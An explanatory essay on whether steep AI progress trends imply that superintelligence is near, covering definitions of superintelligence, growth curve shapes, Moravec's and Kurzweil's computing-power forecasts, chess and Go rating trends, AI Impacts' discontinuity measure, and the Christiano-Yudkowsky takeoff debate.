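# Do steep AI progress curves mean that superintelligence is near?

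## The argument from the curve to superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Many measures of AI have risen steeply and regularly for years, including the computing power that companies use to train AI models and the models' test scores. Some researchers and company heads conclude from these trends that superintelligence is only a few years away. They use trend extrapolation, which means predicting a quantity by assuming that its past rate of change will continue.

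Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, drew this conclusion in a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length. He wrote that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" until AI outperforms people at practically every task. He granted that this progress is not certain to continue. The argument has several parts, and people who reject it often reject different ones.

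### What counts as superintelligence

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It leaves open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can but do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom used a separate term, "weak superintelligence", for a mind with roughly human abilities that merely runs much faster.

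Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower threshold than superintelligence, and a vague one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines it as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are. It would still fall short of superintelligence because it would be only as good as an ordinary person at other tasks.

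Superintelligence requires more than superhuman skill in one field. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but Genewein and colleagues rule out both as superintelligence because each works in a single domain. Morris and colleagues, whose scheme is summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), rate systems separately on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). AlphaGo scores very high on performance and very low on generality. A system's performance curve can therefore rise far above human level without the system getting any closer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

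Other writers define superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom did. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines it as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Because definitions differ, two people can agree about every data point on a chart and still disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive.

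### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially if it grows by the same factor each year. The doubling time is constant in exponential growth and gets shorter in superexponential growth. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale. Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, superexponential growth bends upwards, and a sigmoid starts out straight and then flattens.

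It can be very hard to tell these kinds of growth apart early on. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and somebody measures it once a year. It might double every year, it might start out doubling at the same rate but have a ceiling of 1,000, or its first doubling might take a year and each later one 2 percent less time than the one before.

| Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
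|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 506 | 970 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 17.5 | 2,113 | about 206,000 |

In year 4 the highest value is about 11 percent above the lowest, and a modest measurement error would hide the difference. In year 15 the highest is more than 200 times the lowest. The sigmoid diverges from the exponential especially slowly. The percentage by which it falls short is roughly the share of its ceiling that it has reached, so it is about 10 percent low at a tenth of the ceiling and about 50 percent low at half. The data therefore give little warning of the ceiling to someone who does not know where it is.

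Under the superexponential rule, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinity in year 50. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually lower the growth rate long before that point, so the curve ends up S-shaped. They explain that forecasters struggle to predict this because some forces speed AI progress up, others slow it down, and both may grow exponentially. The long-run result then depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure at the start and can change later.

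### Three premises

Chalmers recommends writing speculative arguments out as premises and a conclusion, because then one can see exactly what an opponent has to deny. The argument from the curve needs three premises:

1. The curve measures the relevant ability.
2. The curve will continue.
3. Some reachable height on the curve is superintelligence, or is enough to automate AI research, which then leads there.

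Denying premise 1 means accepting the data on the chart but disputing what they measure. Some curves track the inputs to AI development rather than the resulting abilities. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They say this rise could produce linear growth in abilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. Other curves track only some abilities. They plot scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to test AI models. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the existing benchmarks for general intelligence miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so their curves must eventually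 flatten even if the underlying abilities keep improving.

A more radical objection to premise 1 is that no single quantity called intelligence exists for a curve to measure. Chalmers thinks the case for superintelligence can survive this objection. It needs only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, and a correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about. But he adds that whether the correlation holds is a substantive question for each ability. A measure of intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom.

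The argument needs the curve in premise 2 to hold only until it reaches the height in premise 3. The usual objection, that no exponential lasts forever, is true but does not by itself contradict the premise. An opponent has to claim that the curve will bend before that point, and ideally explain why. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) concedes that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, because returns to scale could diminish, the judgment of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data, or chips and electricity could run short. The company considers a stall unlikely because it has not yet seen the curve bend. The table above shows both why it would say this and why others might not be reassured. A curve can also break its trend by speeding up, which would make premise 2 false but only bring the date forward.

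Somebody can accept that the curve measures a real ability and will keep rising, but deny premise 3, that the rise ends in superintelligence. A perfect score on an exam that people wrote and can mark might show only that a model has reached the level of good examinees. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are at or near a limit of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, though he finds neither very plausible. He also points out that for any scale of intelligence on which growth looks explosive, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show what a system at a given height on the curve can actually do.

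Evidence for one premise may give little support to the others. For example, another data point on the line is more reason to believe that the trend will hold next year, but it doesn't show whether the test was a good one or what a system ten times as high on the curve as today's could do.

### The direct and the indirect version

Premise 3 contains an "or", so the argument has two versions. In the direct version, the curve itself continues to superintelligence. Amodei gives this version when he says that AI gets better at everything until it is better than people at essentially everything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes this as AI gradually surpassing humans, one capability after another, and notes that it does not by itself imply a sudden acceleration.

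In the indirect version, the line only has to reach the point where AI can do AI research without human help. AI then produces better AI, which does the research better, and so on, in a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, for example, says that delegating more and more of its AI development to AI, if taken far enough and with enough computing power, leads to a system that can design its own successor. The company adds that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

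The idea that machines could design better machines is much older than the progress curves. Chalmers opens his paper by quoting the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make. He had already sketched the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was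 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

Good's reasoning involves no trend line. The indirect version of the argument adds a curve only to estimate when the first machine of this kind will arrive.

The indirect version needs the curve to cover only the skills of AI research, but it also assumes that automated research leads to superintelligence. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption here the proportionality thesis, which holds that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It would fail if, say, a 10 percent gain led to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. The direct version doesn't need this assumption, but its curve has to stay on trend for longer and cover practically every field of intellectual work.

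### Steep and near

The steepness of a progress curve measures how fast AI is improving, but how near superintelligence is also depends on how much improvement is still needed. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so a target would be ten years away if it required a thousandfold increase and twenty if it required a millionfold increase. Even slow progress can be close to its target if little improvement remains.

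Bostrom's 1998 paper gives an example for hardware alone. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. If computing speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Even with the same growth rates, uncertainty about the computing power required moves the date by more than a decade. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, although the paper had made the case for expecting it by about then.

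A steeper curve does shorten the delay caused by underestimating the distance to superintelligence. If the target is a thousand times higher than expected, reaching it takes about ten more doublings, which is ten years with a doubling time of one year and a little over three years with a doubling time of four months. But this helps only if the error has some bound. Bostrom could estimate how much computing a brain does and use that to mark a target range on his axis. There may be no such range for a test score, since nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get, or whether its score would differ from that of a system that is merely very good at the test.

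## Moravec's and Kurzweil's computing-power curves

The first well-known forecasts of this kind extrapolated the price of computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, each estimated how many calculations per second would match a human brain. They then extended the historical fall in prices to predict when an ordinary buyer could afford that much computing.

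### From the retina to the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec reasoned that the retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and motion ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

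This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of large groups of neurons, since simulating every neuron would take far more computing power. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's computing power at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

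His estimate had also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls an estimate of 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second from the early 1970s, based on switching operations in the brain. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. His 1990s estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> came from scaling by volume instead.

According to Moravec, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million times as much computing power, or about 26.6 doublings. He reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match the brain in 2043, 2030 and 2017, respectively. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.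 A tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only five years at the middle rate, so the date depends more on the assumed doubling time.

Moravec chose a price of $1,000 because he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person could do. He did not expect machines to reach full human ability as soon as the hardware was cheap enough. He compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought that at the 1998 rate the water would cover the peaks within another half century.

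### A curve that bends upwards

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

He then plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points bent upwards. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and to one year by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

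log<sub>10</sub> S = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

For 2023 the exponent is 1.23, and 3.4 to that power is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so the formula predicts about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. Kurzweil lowered the brain estimate to 10<sup>16</sup> and kept the date in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He also estimated that simulating each neuron in detail would take 10<sup>19</sup>. The formula reaches that level around 2031, so a target a thousand times larger delays the date by less than nine years if the curve keeps getting steeper.

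| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 | before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | about 2023 |

Kurzweil's better-known predictions are human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, the "Singularity", when people merge with machine intelligence and technology changes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. His curve is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a curve outgrows every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's curve therefore has no mathematical singularity, despite the name he gives the 2045 event.

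### One sigmoid after another

Kurzweil accepted that every technology reaches a limit. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted chips as the fifth technology on his curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had followed its own S-shaped curve, and as it flattened, the next technology took over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

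He also proposed a mechanism in which better computers help engineers design the next ones. Knowledge of how to build computers then grows in proportion to computing power, which produces exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, and combining the two gives the double exponential.

History offers some support. Moravec describes how engineers warned in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips measured 3 micrometres, that chips were near their limits. Similar warnings returned in 1996. The first time, laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. But sustaining that progress was expensive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites economic research which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept Moore's law going by devoting vastly more labour and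 capital to it. Kurzweil's model allows for growing budgets but does not guarantee that they will keep growing fast enough.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis attacked both the data and the reasoning. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) criticizes the data behind a different chart, of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, which Kurzweil used to show that history as a whole accelerates. Kurzweil had taken the data from Modis's own articles. Modis had tried to find independent sets of milestones and largely failed. He had supplied the dates for one set himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added an average of the other sets and counted it as a fifteenth independent source.

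That weakens the historical claim more than the price curve, which is based on actual machines. Modis objected that the price curve is a double exponential only because Kurzweil divides performance by cost. He argued that performance and cost each follow a sigmoid, and that their ratio need not keep accelerating. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he added that a chain of small sigmoids is part of a larger one, which also levels off.

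This is a fair warning about premise 2. As an example, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that extrapolated from accelerating growth and implied an infinite number of people by 2026. But Modis set one ceiling too low. He expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level. His chart tops out at 10 billion transistors per chip, but by 2022 the largest count was 114 billion.

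### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

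Allen expected progress to slow because of what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps finding more variation between neurons. Faster computers would not help much if each discovery made the remaining problem look bigger.

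In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. The complaint is partly justified even for the essay, because in it Kurzweil had called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by scanning and copying the brain. He addressed the brain's complexity in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and, without its repetitions, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. The finished brain is about a billion times more complex, but in his view researchers would need to understand only the design.

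The genome argument is incomplete because a short genome can still be very hard to interpret, and it leaves out what a brain learns after birth. AI made its large advances without settling the dispute. Companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which is closer to Allen's third route than to brain scanning. Kurzweil had mentioned in 2001 that computers would one day read all the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". Allen was right that hardware would not be enough, but his complexity brake applied to neuroscience, which AI researchers turned out not to need much.

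### Thirty-three million times more transistors

Thorstad, a philosopher, compares the growth in hardware with the growth in what computers can do. According to Harris's *Summary* (2024) of his paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad thinks they plainly did not. He also cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

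One answer is that "33 million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, so we learn little from its being false. Thorstad himself says claims this large need a clearer notion of intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, have no natural zero, so a player rated 2,000 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1,000.

Linear gains in ability can also be enough to surpass the best humans. In Moravec's account, chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-millionfold. Their ratings grew far more slowly than their computing power, but they still passed the world champion. Thorstad's objection therefore counts against inferring a millionfold rise in ability from a millionfold rise in hardware, but it doesn't show that the smaller rise in ability will stop short of superintelligence.

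Thorstad argues mainly against the intelligence explosion. In the comments on Harris's summary, the AI researcher Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace human workers and the proceeds pay for more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt and asked for a strong argument to outweigh them, so the two disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof.

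### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast held, but hardware improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an article in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, compares Kurzweil's prediction for 2023 with data in his later book. Computing per $1,000 was around 10<sup>14</sup>, about a hundredth of the 10<sup>16</sup> he predicted. His formula put 10<sup>14</sup> in 2016 or 2017, so the hardware was six or seven years late. Moravec expected that level before 2030. The comparison with his forecast is rough, because the 2023 figure comes from a Google AI chip that does simple arithmetic in bulk, while Moravec counted the instructions of general-purpose computers.

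Moravec's earlier forecasts were much too hopeful. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that engineers could close a millionfold gap in computing power within ten years and that machines might equal humans by the next decade.

Kurzweil's predictions about how people would use the hardware were less accurate than his predictions about the hardware itself. He judged 89 of his 108 predictions from 1999 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. But volunteers from the web forum LessWrong rated 42 percent of his claims for 2009 true, and only 24 percent of those for 2019, according to Letters from Prometheus. Many of the claims that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

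His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 may do better. With three years left, the date no longer looks eccentric, and it roughly matches the conditional forecast Amodei made in January 2026. Whether the prediction comes true depends greatly on its wording. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that an AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". This is plausible for intellectual work but much less so for physical work, since robots remain well behind people at many everyday manual tasks. Moravec had placed both hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the hardest human abilities for machines to match, but machines learned to hold a conversation while still far from matching human hands.

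Even if Kurzweil's 2029 forecast proves right, it would be weak support for the method. His price curve was off by a factor of 100, and the software came from a different source than he expected. Today's leading models also depend on data centres that cost billions of dollars, because companies decided that general AI was worth far more than the $1,000 Moravec had allowed for it. Moravec had seen part of the reason, noting that an owner could train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to any number of machines.

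Computing power is an input to AI, and neither man had a measured rate for converting it into ability, so their argument fails premise 1. According to Moravec, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups could afford only small machines. He blamed this for the field's slow progress. If he was right, the price curve alone could not have predicted that progress, because progress also depended on how much researchers spent.

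In an exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody in AI. If it was the typical one, Hanson argued, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The same price curve gives very different dates under the two readings. Researchers measured a conversion rate from computing power to AI performance only much later, with the scaling laws for language models, which relate computing power to how accurately a model predicts text.

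## Chess and Go, where steady progress ended in sudden defeat

Chess offers a direct measure of ability, because programs can play games and people can count the wins. The usual measure is the Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player wins and down when the player loses. If a program has rating C and its human opponent has rating H, this formula gives the program's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

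E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − C)/400</sup>)

A program with the same rating as its opponent has an expected score of 50 percent. An expected score of 10 percent means that the program is rated 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 9, or about 382 points, below its opponent, and 90 percent means that it is rated 382 points above. To go from 10 to 90 percent, the program has to gain about 763 points, which takes a little over 15 years at 50 points a year.

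### Forty years of chess ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs from 1984 to 2023 by playing them against each other. The rating of its top program rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020. The last column applies the formula to a grandmaster rated 2,600. The result is approximate because ratings from games between computers carry over imperfectly to people.

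| Year | Best program's rating | Expected score against the grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,827 | 1% |
| 1990 | 2,138 | 7% |
| 1993 | 2,235 | 11% |
| 1995 | 2,306 | 16% |
| 2000 | 2,607 | 51% |
| 2005 | 2,808 | 77% |
| 2007 | 2,935 | 87% |
| 2008 | 3,238 | 98% |
| 2020 | 3,573 | 99.6% |

Programs gained about 300 points in the late 1980s and about 300 in the late 1990s, but the first gain raised their expected score by only 6 percentage points and the second by 35. Their expected score passed 10 percent in 1993 and 90 percent in 2008, which matches the 15 years that the formula predicts.

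Thorstad holds that the gains in chess were only linear, but this depends on the scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports readers' objection that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. Under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so at 50 points a year the odds grow tenfold every eight years. The same progress is therefore linear in ratings, exponential in odds and sigmoid in expected score.

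IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, years before desktop programs were good enough to do so. The best program on the Swedish list was then rated 2,418, and the list's leader did not reach 2,800, about the level of the very best humans, until 2004. IBM had built a special machine, so the date of the defeat depended on its budget as well as on the trend. Hanson had raised this ambiguity between the typical computer and the largest one with Moravec.

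Chess engines improved past human level without slowing. Their progress flattened later, and the top rating rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates the ceiling at around 4,000, because a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, so the curve flattened far above human level.

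### Horses

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, turned this pattern into a general argument about automation in his five-minute talk *Horses* (2025). He says that engines improved steadily for two centuries, by about 20 percent a decade, but that "equivalence to horses was sudden". By his account, engines had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, and the United States still had 25 million horses in 1920. About 90 percent of the country's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

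Jones then applies this to himself. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions. Claude was answering 30,000 a month, and he puts its cost at a thousandth of his own.

Jones makes the change in chess sound more abrupt than it was. He says grandmasters went from winning 90 percent of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90 percent ten years later, but at his own rate of 50 rating points a year the change takes 15 years, and by 2000 the best programs were already about level with a typical grandmaster. His horse example also treats steam and petrol engines as a single line of progress, though petrol engines replaced most of the horses. His own case is the most direct evidence, but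 it concerns one task, answering questions, which he notes was only part of his job. If each task in a job has its own threshold, machines could take over the job gradually even if they took over each task quickly.

### Telling a surprise from a discontinuity

A result can surprise nearly everybody and still lie on the earlier trend. To check, one has to extend the trend as it stood before the event and see how early the result came. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for many technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years:

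jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers count jumps of more than 10 years as discontinuities and those of at least 100 years as large. They call a discontinuity robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

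The top computer chess rating rose by 303 points in 2008, the biggest one-year rise in the record. The average since 1984 had been about 57 points a year, so 2008 brought 5.3 years of progress in one and put the rating a little over four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the rise partly to faster test computers and partly to a new program. It finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, so the defeat of the grandmasters was not a discontinuity by that test.

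Other technologies did jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and traced them to 63 events. Of the 88, 39 were large. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one of these. The researchers chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

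Some of these jumps came from steady progress on a different measure. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft steadily got faster and flew further, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. The first intercontinental missiles broke the speed record in a similar way, and Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted it.

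A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. Nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, though they were not clearly cheaper per unit of destruction. Penicillin caused no sudden break in the trend of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast.

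### AlphaGo

Go programs had improved for decades before DeepMind's AlphaGo, but they were still much weaker than the best human players. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the Lee match, disputes the common story that experts had thought a program this strong was a decade away. Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone, had said so. But Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, had told Brundage a year earlier that it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, so these opinions are weak evidence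 of what the field as a whole expected.

He also argues that much of the jump came from greater resources. Other Go projects had perhaps one or two people, while DeepMind had 15 to 20. The smallest version of AlphaGo, on 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. The public record combines results from machines of very different sizes. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at a 2014 event ran on two-core laptops.

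Hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's gain over earlier programs. Running on a single computer with eight graphics chips, it lost only one of about 500 games against other programs. Its main new feature was a pair of neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. Facebook's researchers and Zen's developers were already getting good results with neural networks in their own Go programs, so part of the gain would probably have come without DeepMind.

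How far AlphaGo departed from the trend became a test case in a long argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study how to make advanced AI safe. Christiano expects AI progress to be mostly gradual, and Yudkowsky expects it to end in a sudden leap. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about one "stone", a fixed difference in Elo, per year. AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, and he attributed one of these to hardware. The first win over a top human was therefore roughly what the trend implied.

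AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned entirely by playing itself, was much further ahead. Christiano, who called it AlphaZero, put it 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, a difference of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for ratings inflated by self-play, but his best guess was about ten years.

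AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump of at least ten years' progress at the previous rate, so whether Go qualifies depends on the hardware adjustment. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts describes Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" as particularly important to check. AI Impacts' published case studies include chess but not Go. On the available figures, the Go victory itself was close to the trend, and the improvement that followed was probably a modest discontinuity.

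### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero was impressive but thought it a poor model for the arrival of powerful AI. Few people had been working on Go, so one well-funded team could leap ahead. In his view, many teams in a large industry look for every improvement, and somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. He therefore expects big jumps to become rarer as spending on AI rises. He also predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

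Yudkowsky replied that people may learn little from a smooth measure about the abilities they care about. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Someone who later found the right measure would see the same rate of growth throughout.

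Yudkowsky also expects real jumps, especially once AI can improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases on average 0.999 new ones, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction can grow without limit. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky objected that the mediocre stage might last days, not years.

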